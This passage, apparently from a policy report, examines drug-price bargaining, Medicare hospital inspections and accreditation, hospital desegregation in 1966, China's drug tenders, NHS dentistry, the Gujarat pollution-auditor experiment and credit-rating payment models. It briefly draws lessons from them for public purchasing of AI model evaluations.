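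In 2021, the US Government Accountability Office compared what the Department of Veterans Affairs and Medicare had paid for 399 drugs in 2017. The department paid on average 54 per cent less per unit, after rebates and discounts, although Medicare's drug programme covered far more people. The law entitles the department to a minimum discount on brand-name drugs. The department also keeps one national list of preferred drugs, so it can steer patients away from a product that costs too much. Medicare's plans have less freedom to exclude drugs from their lists.

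Germany has many health insurers rather than a single payer, but they negotiate new drug prices through one national association. The negotiations follow an official assessment of how much each drug improves on existing treatment. If the association and the manufacturer can't agree, an arbitration board sets the price. The manufacturer therefore faces something close to a single buyer on price.

Legal limits on prices also depend on buying power, because a ceiling would achieve little if companies could leave the market without losing much revenue. Medicare's threat to tax companies that refuse to negotiate works because few could give up Medicare and Medicaid together. New Zealand couldn't copy it, since some companies might leave rather than accept a low price to avoid a tax. Pharmac instead relies on a real budget limit and the presence of substitutes. No study can cleanly divide the savings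 between law and buying power, since companies negotiate with both in mind. In the talks that produced all nine of Medicare's agreed prices, companies faced the tax if they refused to take part.

A sole public buyer of AI evaluations would have the size without the law, and would need separate legislation to threaten a developer.

### Refusals, late launches and shortages

A payer that can refuse a drug will sometimes do so, and patients then go without. Pharmac funded a nine-week course of Herceptin for early breast cancer but not the usual twelve months, because it doubted the longer course was worth the extra money. After the 2008 election, the new government paid for twelve months from outside Pharmac's budget. In 2024, ministers promised Pharmac an extra NZ$604 million over four years for cancer drugs and other medicines it had not been able to afford. Governments can raise a budget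 cap when voters object to it, so a drug company may do better to wait for a public campaign than to lower its price.

Sole supply also leaves a country with no replacement ready if the factory stops. A payer can lower this risk by keeping a second supplier or requiring reserve stocks, though it gives up part of the saving. Tendering isn't the only cause of shortages, since the US has many buyers and still runs short of cheap generic drugs. Brand changes can also upset patients. After long shortages of oestrogen patches, Pharmac decided in 2024 to fund one main brand, but reversed the decision in 2025 after many women said that this brand suited them less well.

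Companies can also refuse to sell. Some never submit a drug to NICE, which then ends the appraisal without a recommendation. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Is the government's pricing dispute with industry affecting medicines access for patients?* reports that an average of 10 per cent of appraisals ended early between 2008 and 2019. The share rose to 19 per cent in 2019/20, after NICE began to assess nearly every new drug. Part of the rise therefore came from NICE assessing more drugs, including some that were never likely to pass. NICE has told its board that not every product will be cost-effective.

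Industry figures show a gap in access. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, a reply to Cross and colleagues, reports that of the drugs launched worldwide between 2012 and 2021, 85 per cent were available in the US, 61 per cent in Germany and 59 per cent in the UK. But ABPI's *Are NHS patients keeping up with European neighbours* ranks England seventh of 36 European countries for access to recently approved drugs, so strict purchasing has not put it near the bottom. Availability is also a loose measure of access, since an American patient may be unable to pay for a drug that is on sale.

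The hardest harm to measure is the loss of drugs that companies never develop because they expect to earn too little. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, estimated that the 2022 law would mean about 13 fewer new drugs over 30 years, out of about 1,300. Philipson and Durie, economists at the University of Chicago, had estimated that an earlier version of the bill would prevent 135 new drugs by 2039. The two estimates differ tenfold because nobody knows how strongly research spending responds to expected revenue.

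A small country can argue that its own prices hardly affect that revenue. Cross and colleagues make this point about the UK and find little evidence that British prices influence global investment. The reply calls this a collective action fallacy, because every payer is small compared with the world market, and if each reasoned this way, companies would get too little money for research. The objection is fair, but it doesn't settle how much a country should pay. If the world needs to spend more on drug research, governments could also fund it directly.

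### How the UK agreed to pay more

The American government takes a similar view, that other countries pay too little for drugs and leave Americans to cover the cost of research. In his office's announcement, *U.S. Government Announces Agreement in Principle with the United Kingdom*, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that American patients had been forced to subsidise drugs in other developed countries. During 2025 the US threatened high tariffs on imported medicines. According to Pharmacy.biz, British drug exports to the US were worth at least £5 billion a year, about a fifth of the UK's goods exports there.

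On 1 December 2025 the US and UK governments announced a preliminary deal. USTR published the full terms in April 2026 in *Arrangement Between the Government of the United States of America* (2026). The UK agreed to raise its spending on new medicines from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent of national income by 2036, reaching 0.35 per cent by the end of 2028 and 0.4 per cent by the end of 2030. Spending on all medicines is to rise from 10 to 12 per cent of the NHS budget. The NHS will also pay a 25 per cent higher net price, but only for medicines launched after the deal.

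The UK weakened both of its price controls to do this. It raised NICE's threshold to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY, the first formal increase since NICE was founded in 1999. At the new upper limit, the drug that adds 0.5 QALYs can cost £17,500 more than the old treatment, up from £15,000. NICE also adopted a new way of scoring patients' quality of life, which tends to give a new drug more QALYs for the same medical benefit. Companies' repayment rate for newer medicines under VPAG fell to 14.5 per cent in 2026, and the UK promised to keep it at or below 15 per cent until the scheme ends.

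Other clauses bar the UK from offsetting the higher prices with new discounts, taxes or fees, or by making the drugs harder for patients to get. A payer that accepts a higher list price would normally ask for a bigger rebate or limit the drug to fewer patients, and the UK has given up much of its freedom to do either. The UK must also work with the drug industry on a replacement for VPAG, due by January 2029, and consider options that bring "substantially lower claw-back rates" for some medicines.

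In return, the US promised not to put tariffs on British medicines until 19 January 2029, provided the large British drug companies sign and keep separate pricing agreements with Washington. It also offered some protection from its "most favoured nation" policy, under which Medicaid seeks prices in line with those in a group of other rich countries.

That policy threatens low-price countries even without a tariff. Suppose a company sells 10,000 courses of a drug a year to the NHS and 50,000 to Medicaid. A £1,000 discount for the NHS costs the company £10 million. If Medicaid's price has to fall by the same amount, the discount costs £60 million, and the company has a much stronger reason to refuse it or keep the drug out of Britain. *Cost-effectiveness thresholds used in the United States vs most favored nations* points out that companies could align prices by raising them abroad or restricting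 supply there. Under the deal, Medicaid won't base its price on the British one when that is the lowest in the group.

The NHS remained by far the largest buyer of medicines in the UK, but it lost bargaining power because the US government could threaten something the British government valued more than cheap drugs. British companies also pressed for change. In September 2025 AstraZeneca paused a £200 million expansion in Cambridge and blamed British drug prices. In March 2026 ministers took powers to tell NICE what threshold to use. NICE defended the change by saying that an elected government should decide how much a tax-funded health service spends.

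Several leading frontier developers are American, so a foreign body that bought evaluations of their models on terms they disliked could face similar pressure from the US government.

### The disputed bill

Cross and colleagues estimate that the deal will cost the English NHS an extra £44.7 billion by the end of 2036, compared with keeping spending at 0.3 per cent of national income. They assume that the UK meets each spending target and that the economy grows by 1.5 per cent a year. BMJ Group, whose journal published the analysis, says the money will come out of other NHS care unless the government provides more funding.

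Only £2.6 billion of the cost falls before the end of 2028. About 94 per cent comes after that, when the American promise on tariffs will have almost run out. Either government can end the deal with six months' notice. The UK could leave before paying most of the cost, but it would then face the threat of tariffs again.

Cross and colleagues estimate 229,000 extra deaths by 2036. They take statistical estimates of how death rates have changed with NHS spending and apply them to the money that new drugs would absorb. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* objects that this calculation gives no value to the health that the extra spending buys and leaves out the fall in drug prices, often by more than 90 per cent, once patents expire. The reply tests the method on a recent pay rise for hospital doctors in England and gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths, a result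 it treats as absurd.

The reply casts more doubt on the death toll than on the £45 billion. The spending targets are in the deal, and if the NHS budget doesn't grow to match them, the money has to come from other NHS spending. It is less clear what patients would get in return. Cross and colleagues expect the NHS mainly to pay more for drugs it would have bought anyway. But a 25 per cent price rise on every new medicine would lift spending only from 0.3 to 0.375 per cent of national income. The rest of the targeted increase would have to come from wider use, more new drugs or further price rises, and the first two would bring patients some benefit.

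NICE already recommends 91 per cent of the medicines it evaluates, around 70 a year, and expects the higher threshold to add three to five. According to the reply, the largest gains should come from drugs that companies never submit, which the 91 per cent excludes. *Have NICE's Increased Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds Improved Technology Appraisal Outcomes?* found that the share of appraisals abandoned because the company sent no evidence fell from 24.2 per cent in 2025 to 19.2 per cent after the new threshold took effect, an early sign of change based on small numbers. In September 2026, NICE approved the drug Enhertu for a type of breast cancer after a two-year delay over its cost.

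The industry puts the benefit higher. In November 2026 the ABPI said the new thresholds could benefit 15,000 patients a year, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*. The ABPI's members profit from higher prices, and its patient count doesn't show how much each patient gains or what other patients lose. The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, has argued that the same money would do twice as much good in existing services such as general practice, according to pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS* (2026).

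Some of the return may come as investment. In April 2026 AstraZeneca announced £300 million of spending in Cambridge and Macclesfield, which its chief executive and the prime minister both credited to the deal. ABPI's *Green shoots for UK pharma investment* (2026) counts £2 billion of new pharmaceutical investment in the UK since September 2025. Neither figure shows how much companies would have invested without the deal. Cross and colleagues add that the UK imports more medicines than it exports, so much of the extra NHS money will go to multinational companies. They also report that a US Supreme Court ruling cut the threatened tariff from 100 to 10 per cent, which makes the promise of no tariffs worth much less than it seemed in December 2025.

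The government has declined to publish its own assessment of the costs, saying that publication could harm policy development, international relations and commercial interests. Its public estimate of about £1 billion covers only the current spending period. Bone (2026), in *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal*, reports that on 15 September 2026 the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, to investigate whether the deal offers value for money.

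## What health payers have achieved with minimum service rules

A national payer can refuse to pay a hospital that is unsafe, just as it can refuse to cover a drug that costs too much. Any hospital that wants money from US Medicare must meet federal health and safety rules called the conditions of participation. Medicare pays only for its own members, but the rules protect nearly every patient in the hospital, because a hospital can't easily keep separate standards of nursing or fire safety for Medicare members and everyone else.

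### Medicare's conditions for hospitals

The conditions include rules on nursing, infection control, medical records, patients' rights and the building. Some are easy to check. For example, a hospital must provide nursing around the clock and must tell patients in writing if it doesn't have a doctor available day and night. Others depend more on the inspector's judgement, such as the requirement that staff do enough to stop infections spreading.

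State inspectors visit hospitals on Medicare's behalf and grade the faults they find. CMS's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026) sets out the grades. A "standard-level" fault is a failure to meet one part of a condition. A "condition-level" fault is serious enough to endanger patients or limit the hospital's ability to give adequate care. The worst grade, "immediate jeopardy", is for faults that have caused serious injury or death or are likely to. A hospital that doesn't correct a condition-level fault can lose both its Medicare agreement and its Medicaid income.

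Few hospital faults are graded immediate jeopardy, the most serious level. *Why 20 hospitals have been at risk of losing CMS funding*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites a study that counted 30,808 faults over ten years, of which 730, or 2.4 per cent, received that grade.

Rules like these can become habits. In a *Supporting Statement* to the White House budget office, CMS says that much of the record-keeping the conditions once forced on hospitals is now normal practice. CMS has a reason to say so, because when federal agencies estimate how much paperwork a rule creates, they don't have to count work that businesses would do anyway.

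### Private inspectors in place of public ones

Most hospitals never have a routine state inspection, because the law lets them qualify for Medicare by passing an inspection from a private accreditor that CMS has approved. According to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), 82 per cent of Medicare's 4,272 general hospitals qualified this way in 2021. Four accreditors competed for this work, but one, the Joint Commission, accredited more than 2,900 of the roughly 3,500 hospitals. Accreditors inspect each hospital at least every three years and charge it a fee.

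CMS has tested the accreditors by sending state inspectors to a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without telling the inspectors what the accreditor found. In the year to September 2019, state inspectors visited 99 hospitals and found serious ("condition-level") faults at 48 of them. The accreditor had missed at least one of these faults at 42 of the 48, or seven in eight. CMS reports a "disparity rate" of 42 per cent because it divides by all 99 hospitals. In the following year, state inspectors visited 40 hospitals before the pandemic stopped the inspections, and accreditors had missed serious faults at 18 of them.

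These figures probably make the accreditors look worse than they were. A single missed fault counts against the whole inspection, even if the accreditor found several others. Some faults could have appeared in the weeks between the two visits, and state inspectors make mistakes too. Many of the missed faults concerned the building, including its fire protection. Even so, the Joint Commission missed serious faults in care or management at 31 per cent of the hospitals in its 2019 sample, and faults in the building at 23 per cent.

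CMS (2026) also says in a fact sheet that some facilities kept their accreditation after Medicare had expelled them over safety, and that some accreditors warned hospitals before a visit. Accreditors sold advice to the facilities they inspected, often just before the inspection. A rule that CMS (2026) announced in June will require accreditors, from June 2027, to arrive unannounced and use Medicare's conditions as their minimum standard. It will bar them from selling a hospital a practice inspection before its first real one or in the 12 months before a repeat. Hospitals will still choose their accreditor and pay its fee.

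The same rule phases out the repeat inspections that produced the 42 per cent figure. ASHRM, an association for hospital risk managers, explains that state staff will instead watch accreditors at work. This spares hospitals a second inspection, but accreditors may be more careful than usual while being watched. CMS will also have fewer independent results to compare with the accreditors' own. A government that let private evaluators certify AI models on its behalf would also have to choose between observing the evaluators and repeating some of their tests, and repeating tests would reveal more.

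### A penalty that officials hesitate to use

Medicare rarely carries out its threat to expel a hospital. *Actions to Terminate Problem Hospitals From Medicare Are Inadequate* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined five regions over about three years in the late 1980s. Inspectors there found 195 hospitals breaking Medicare's conditions. Within the 90 days the rules allow, 147 corrected their faults and Medicare expelled two. The other 46 missed the deadline and stayed in the programme.

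Some officials told GAO that they would expel a hospital only if it had a history of serious problems and seemed unwilling to fix them. Some also doubted the state inspectors' findings. State governments had smaller penalties and used them routinely. They fined hospitals, publicised the faults in local media or stopped new admissions until the hospital had made repairs.

Expulsion can also hurt the patients it is meant to protect. Becker's Hospital Review's *Illinois hospital loses Medicare funding* reports that CMS expelled Weiss Memorial Hospital in Chicago from Medicare, effective 9 August 2025, over problems with its nursing, emergency services and building. Medicare had provided 56 per cent of the hospital's revenue in 2023. The hospital said it closed its emergency department the day before the expulsion took effect because of the lost funding. CMS didn't cause the whole collapse, since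 the hospital had already evacuated its inpatient wards in June when the air conditioning failed. But the neighbourhood lost its emergency department, and officials must weigh that risk whenever they consider expelling a hospital.

A hospital that expects to get more time can also return to poor practices. In January 2026, inspectors found immediate jeopardy at Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, for the fourth time since 2019. According to *Mission Hospital in ‘substantial compliance’ with CMS* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), CMS extended the hospital's deadline to late July, the hospital hired consultants and passed an inspection that month, and CMS withdrew its threat in August. Mission corrected the faults under threat, as did most of the hospitals GAO examined, but its earlier corrections hadn't lasted.

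### How Medicare desegregated hospitals in 1966

Medicare's first months provide the strongest evidence that a payer can change what hospitals do. In early 1966 many American hospitals still turned Black patients away or put them in separate wards. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had banned racial discrimination by any institution that took federal money. That should have ended segregation at about 6,000 southern hospitals and clinics, but "really almost nothing happened", the civil rights lawyer Michael Meltsner recalls in Bunk's *Medicare and the Desegregation of Health Care*. At the time, hospitals got little of their income from the federal government, so they had little to lose by ignoring the ban.

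Medicare was due to start paying hospitals in July 1966. Peter Libassi, who led a small civil rights unit in the federal health department, says in WHYY's *Medicare and the desegregation of health care* that hospitals hoped to get about 25 per cent of their income from the department that year. The Public Health Service wrote to hospitals that they could join only if they complied with Title VI, even if they met every other requirement. Each had to return a signed assurance and a questionnaire by 15 March, and officials would then visit.

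The Common Reader's *Of Medicine and Desegregation* reports that a January 1966 review found at least two thirds of hospitals in southern and border states out of compliance, and that more than 4,000 hospitals still had to change. Officials decided that no money should go to a hospital where race affected the treatment of patients, employees or medical staff. They also refused to allow a gradual transition. In 1955 the Supreme Court had told school districts to desegregate "with all deliberate speed", and many in the South had used the phrase to delay for a decade.

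*Hospital Title VI Enforcement During the implementation of Medicare* (Smith, 2023) recounts that the office in charge had a staff of five and no travel budget, and had to certify almost 8,000 facilities by July. It borrowed inspectors from other parts of the government. Inspectors with little training could apply the rule, because they could walk through the wards and see whether Black and white patients shared rooms. Black hospital workers and local civil rights groups also told inspectors when a hospital had changed only on paper.

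Most hospitals complied within months. Philip Lee, then a senior federal health official, later wrote that 95 per cent of hospitals were receiving Black patients by February 1967, according to Stanford Medicine's *Desegregating hospitals*. With the January 1966 review, this suggests that thousands of hospitals changed in about a year. The comparison is rough because a hospital could admit Black patients and still break the rule by putting them in separate rooms.

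Hospitals largely ignored Title VI, the civil rights law against discrimination in federally funded programs, for well over a year while little of their income depended on it. Medicare's money then put pressure on them to comply. Private doctors faced no such financial threat, because the government decided that Medicare's payments for their services did not count as federal assistance under Title VI. A doctor could therefore keep a segregated waiting room and still treat Medicare patients.

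### Did desegregation save infants' lives?

In *Civil Rights, the War on Poverty, and Black-White Convergence in Infant Mortality*, Almond, Chay and Greenstone (2006) tried to measure how the change affected health. Black infants in the US have long been far more likely to die than white infants, but the gap narrowed sharply between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. They focused on deaths between the ages of one month and one year. Many of these deaths were from pneumonia and diarrhoea, which hospitals could then treat, whereas doctors could do much less for babies born too early.

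Hospitals in Mississippi qualified for Medicare at different times, so Almond and colleagues could compare counties. The death rate among Black infants fell faster in counties with a qualifying hospital than in those without one. The researchers concluded that desegregation had allowed 5,000 to 7,000 more Black infants to survive between 1965 and 1975.

This kind of comparison works only if death rates in the two groups of counties would otherwise have moved in parallel. The Cato Institute, a think tank that published a summary of a later study, objects that the death rate among Black infants was already falling steeply and that the first study didn't allow for this. The later study used records from Mississippi and four other southern states where support for segregation was especially strong. It found no evidence that access to a qualifying hospital reduced these deaths, or that the campaign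 led more Black mothers to give birth in hospital. Its estimates were precise, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result.

The later study covers more places and accounts for the earlier trend, so its result deserves more weight. There is still good evidence that the payment rule opened hospitals to Black patients, but not that it saved many infants. A hospital could pass the inspection by changing which patients it admitted and where it placed them, and neither change guaranteed equal treatment.

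### Cheap medicines and a quality test in China

China's national drug tenders combine a very large order with a minimum standard. Hospitals first report how much of a medicine they expect to use. The National Healthcare Security Administration, which oversees the public insurance that covers about 95 per cent of the population, then promises the lowest bidders a large part of that amount. The first tender, a pilot in 11 cities in 2018, cut the prices of 25 medicines by an average of 52 per cent.

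A company that makes a copy of a medicine can bid only if the copy has passed an equivalence test. For most tablets, volunteers take the copy and the original at different times, and researchers measure how much of the drug reaches the blood. The copy normally has to deliver between 80 and 125 per cent of what the original does. China's drug regulator had been pressing companies to run such tests since 2016, but progress was slow. The tenders gave companies a much stronger reason to test, because those without a pass could not compete for most of the hospital market.

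Prices kept falling. In the tenth round, in December 2024, one company offered aspirin for less than half a US cent a tablet, and foreign companies' original brands won almost no contracts. In January 2025 doctors in Shanghai complained publicly about the quality of the winning medicines. Zheng Minhua, a senior surgeon at the city's Ruijin Hospital, described anaesthetics that didn't put patients to sleep and blood pressure drugs that didn't lower blood pressure. People also noticed that the regulator had published identical test results for different companies' products. The regulator blamed editing errors and apologised.

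The insurance agency sent investigators to Shanghai and reported that most of the complaints were based on hearsay or personal impressions. It pointed to hospital studies in which the cheap copies had worked as well as the originals. The agency was defending its own programme, and the doctors had not published their own data, so outsiders couldn't easily tell who was right.

The agency nevertheless changed the rules for the next round, in October 2025. Bidders needed experience making that type of medicine and a clean recent record in factory inspections. Hospitals could ask for a particular brand, and the lowest bidders had to explain their prices and promise that they weren't selling below cost. These changes address a weakness in the original test, which a company passes once, with a batch it has a strong incentive to make carefully. If the company later uses cheaper ingredients to survive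 on a very low price, only further testing or factory inspections will reveal it. An AI evaluator could pass a similar entrance test with its best staff and then send less experienced people to do the work.

### Dentists who can leave the NHS

The NHS is by far the largest buyer of hospital care in England, but it has much less power over dentists. Most dental practices are private businesses that can treat NHS patients, private patients or both. Since 2006 the NHS contract has paid a practice a fixed yearly sum for a target number of "units of dental activity". A check-up earns one unit and a filling earns three. Until November 2022, a dentist who filled six teeth in one course of treatment also earned three units, so patients who needed many fillings were the least profitable. Since then, treating three or more teeth has earned five units.

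A dental practice that falls well short of its target has to pay money back. This penalty is less serious than it would be for a supplier with no other customers, because a dentist can give up part of the contract and fill the time with private patients, who often pay more for the same work.

The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in April 2025 that only 40 per cent of adults in England had seen an NHS dentist in the two years to March 2024, down from 49 per cent before the pandemic. The NHS had tried paying practices an extra £15 to £50 for each new patient. The committee found that the scheme cost at least £88 million and the number of new patients fell by 3 per cent. Some of the money presumably paid for patients the practices would have seen anyway.

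In December 2025 the government announced changes to the dental contract from April 2026. Practices must set aside part of their NHS work for urgent cases, at a higher fee than before, and can earn larger payments for treating patients with severe decay or gum disease. The government has promised a more thorough reform before the next election. The usual measure of access counts visits over two years, so it can't yet show the full effect. The new duty to see urgent cases has the same weakness as the old targets, because dentists can still leave the NHS if they think the fee is too low.

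A dentist who leaves the NHS must still follow safety rules set by law, but is no longer bound by the NHS contract's rules on prices and urgent appointments. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health services in England, can shut an unsafe private practice because the law requires all practices to register with it.

### What a supplier stands to lose

A hospital or dental practice, like a developer with a flawed model, weighs the cost of fixing a fault against what it would lose if inspectors found it. Dentists with plenty of private patients have little NHS income to lose. A hospital can carry on as before if its accreditor misses a fault, and even if inspectors catch it, the hospital may doubt that Medicare will stop paying.

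GAO's figures suggest that risk was roughly 4 per cent, since Medicare expelled on time two of the 48 hospitals that hadn't corrected their faults within 90 days. For a hospital that got $50 million a year from Medicare, that is an average loss of about $2 million, which could be less than the cost of the repairs. Managers may still have feared expulsion more than this average suggests, since it could close the hospital. The 1966 threat was easier to believe because Medicare hadn't yet started paying. Officials could keep a hospital out without taking away money it already relied on, and the hospital had to prove it complied before it got anything.

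A sole public buyer of AI evaluations could copy this by requiring evaluators to qualify before their first contract. But the threat of exclusion would not affect developers, because they get no income from the evaluation budget.

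## Experiments and comparisons on who pays the auditor

American hospitals choose and pay the accreditors that inspect them for Medicare, and those accreditors have missed many serious faults. Payment may not be the reason. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services couldn't tell, because it had no comparison group of hospitals whose accreditors someone else chose and paid. An experiment on factory pollution in India did include a group of factories whose auditors someone else chose and paid.

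### Buying a pollution audit in Gujarat

Since 1996, a court order has required highly polluting factories in the state of Gujarat to have an outside audit every year. Auditors visit a plant three times, measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and send their findings to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. When the experiment began in 2009, each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

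Many auditors can't have taken all the measurements at the prices they charged, even though the rules looked strict. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 (then about $200 to $300). The regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly used them.

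For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to follow new rules for two years. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

The new rules changed four things. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. They paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, using money they had raised for the study. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the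 next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

This bonus rewarded accurate readings, whatever they showed, so an auditor whose plants were clean lost nothing. That avoids the problem Bova et al. found with bounties for catching violations.

### Readings just under the limit

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in chimney gases, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, so some auditors were apparently writing down a safe number without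 measuring anything.

Across all pollutants, the colleges found 56 per cent of readings within the limit, and the auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher. Duflo and colleagues therefore estimate that 29 per cent of audits under the old rules falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, making auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass. But auditors under the new rules still reported 39 per cent of their dust readings as just below the limit, while the colleges found only 14 per cent in that range.

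Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. Even if more honest or competent firms volunteered for the new scheme, that can't explain the difference, because the firm had the same owners and equipment in both places. The extra income can't explain it either, because the firm could have spent it on better work everywhere.

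A stricter test compares each firm's readings with the colleges' readings at the same plants. By that measure, the new rules roughly halved under-reporting by the same firms, but the sample was small enough that chance could explain the result.

### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new rules polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, reports a 28 per cent reduction. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. Part of the effect came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that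 those readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where a plant was less than 50 per cent over. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had lost its water or electricity at least once. The experiment gave better information to a regulator that already punished heavy polluters. Paying auditors from a central fund would have reduced pollution much less in a state without such a regulator.

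The same project also tested more frequent inspections. Retired staff from the regulator carried out extra inspections at randomly chosen plants, which raised the average from about two a year to four. In a preliminary analysis, Duflo and colleagues found that these plants received more citations but did not pollute significantly less. They suggest that too many steps still separated an inspection from punishment. Pollution fell by an estimated 0.1 standard deviations or so, but this estimate is too uncertain to show that better audits work and extra inspections don't.

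Even under threat of closure, between 26 and 36 per cent of plants in each group filed no audit report each year. Some had closed or believed the rule didn't apply to them, but others took the risk. Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants were the most likely not to file. If developers could refuse testing, those expecting the worst results would have the same reason to do so.

### Four changes in one package

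The experiment can't show what central payment does by itself. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and the researchers doubted that some of the changes would work alone. A plant could still bribe a centrally paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. If plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. And an auditor assigned at random would still cut corners if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

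There is some evidence about the separate effects of the new rules. Reported pollution at plants under those rules had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, while the comparison group showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but it started for every auditor in the scheme at once, so something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms that had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that the colleges might re-check those plants too.

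The flat fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying, whereas a sole buyer might use its position to push fees down. In Gujarat, auditors who were paid low fees had made up some of their results. But the higher fee was probably not enough to make auditors honest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more, while the fee rose by only 21,000. An average auditor could have earned more by taking the new fee and still making up the numbers, but the re-checks made that risky.

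Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions, and that auditors and re-checkers might start to collude if the scheme ran longer than two years.

### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leadership approved the reform in 2012, but the court that had created the audit scheme did not agree until 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random for a fixed fee, which J-PAL says the plants still pay. Gujarat therefore took away the plants' power to choose an auditor or negotiate the fee without becoming the buyer.

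It also left out the re-checks. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports that officials were still reading the audit reports themselves and had not sent anyone to re-measure. A former official explained that the regulator had adopted only the practical suggestions. In *The plumbing of third party audits* (2017), the blogger gulzar05 had objected that the experiment's design was too demanding for weak public bodies to run. On this view, a trial of assignment and central payment without re-checks would have been more useful, because a government could manage it.

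There is some evidence of problems with the audits since the reform. India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), which examines public bodies, looked at audit reports for 26 industrial sites from 2017 to 2019. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, says that some pollution readings did not match the regulator's own inspections or the automatic monitors at the plants. It doesn't say how many readings differed or whether the auditors' figures were too low. The sites also included refineries and power stations, which are far larger than the plants in the experiment. In 2018 the state government abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts, leaving fewer people to do re-checks. CMS is also giving up its repeat inspections of hospitals. Cutting re-checks is an easy way to save money, because without them it can take years for anyone to notice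 that the audits have got worse.

Another Indian state, Odisha, planned a system closer to public purchasing. Under the Odisha State Pollution Control Board's *Third party inspection of medium risk industries (Orange category)* (2017), the board would choose auditors at random and pay them itself, charging each plant 15,000 or 25,000 rupees a year to cover the cost. 3ie found in 2019 that Odisha had not put the plan into practice.

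In August 2025 India's national government issued rules that call for random assignment of environmental auditors across the country (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines and still include company-commissioned audits among auditors' duties. They give auditors a legal right to enter a site, take samples and see documents when the government has assigned the work.

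### Credit ratings paid for by borrowers or investors

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for these grades, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. For about four years, the two agencies graded many of the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors still paid S&P.

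*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses Moody's grade for each bond as a benchmark for S&P's. S&P's grades were lower than Moody's while investors were paying S&P. After S&P began charging issuers instead, its grades rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds that promised larger fees or came from weaker borrowers, for which an agency had the most to gain by being generous.

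Higher ratings can also be more accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same switches and compared agencies that had begun charging issuers with those that still charged investors. The agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults, and predicted them earlier. Bonsall argues that a contract with the issuer helps an agency get non-public information. If this is right, an issuer that pays an agency gets favourable treatment but also gives the agency more information. A public payer for AI evaluations could therefore lose information that developers share only with evaluators they have hired, unless the law required developers to share it.

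Later comparisons don't clearly favor one payment model either. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. The two kinds of agency also differ in staff, size and methods, so comparisons like this can't isolate the effect of who pays the way the Gujarat experiment isolated the effect of its package. Comparing teams within one agency avoids part of this problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of complex debt products which found that the agency's internal monitoring team judged them more accurately than the team closer to the business side.

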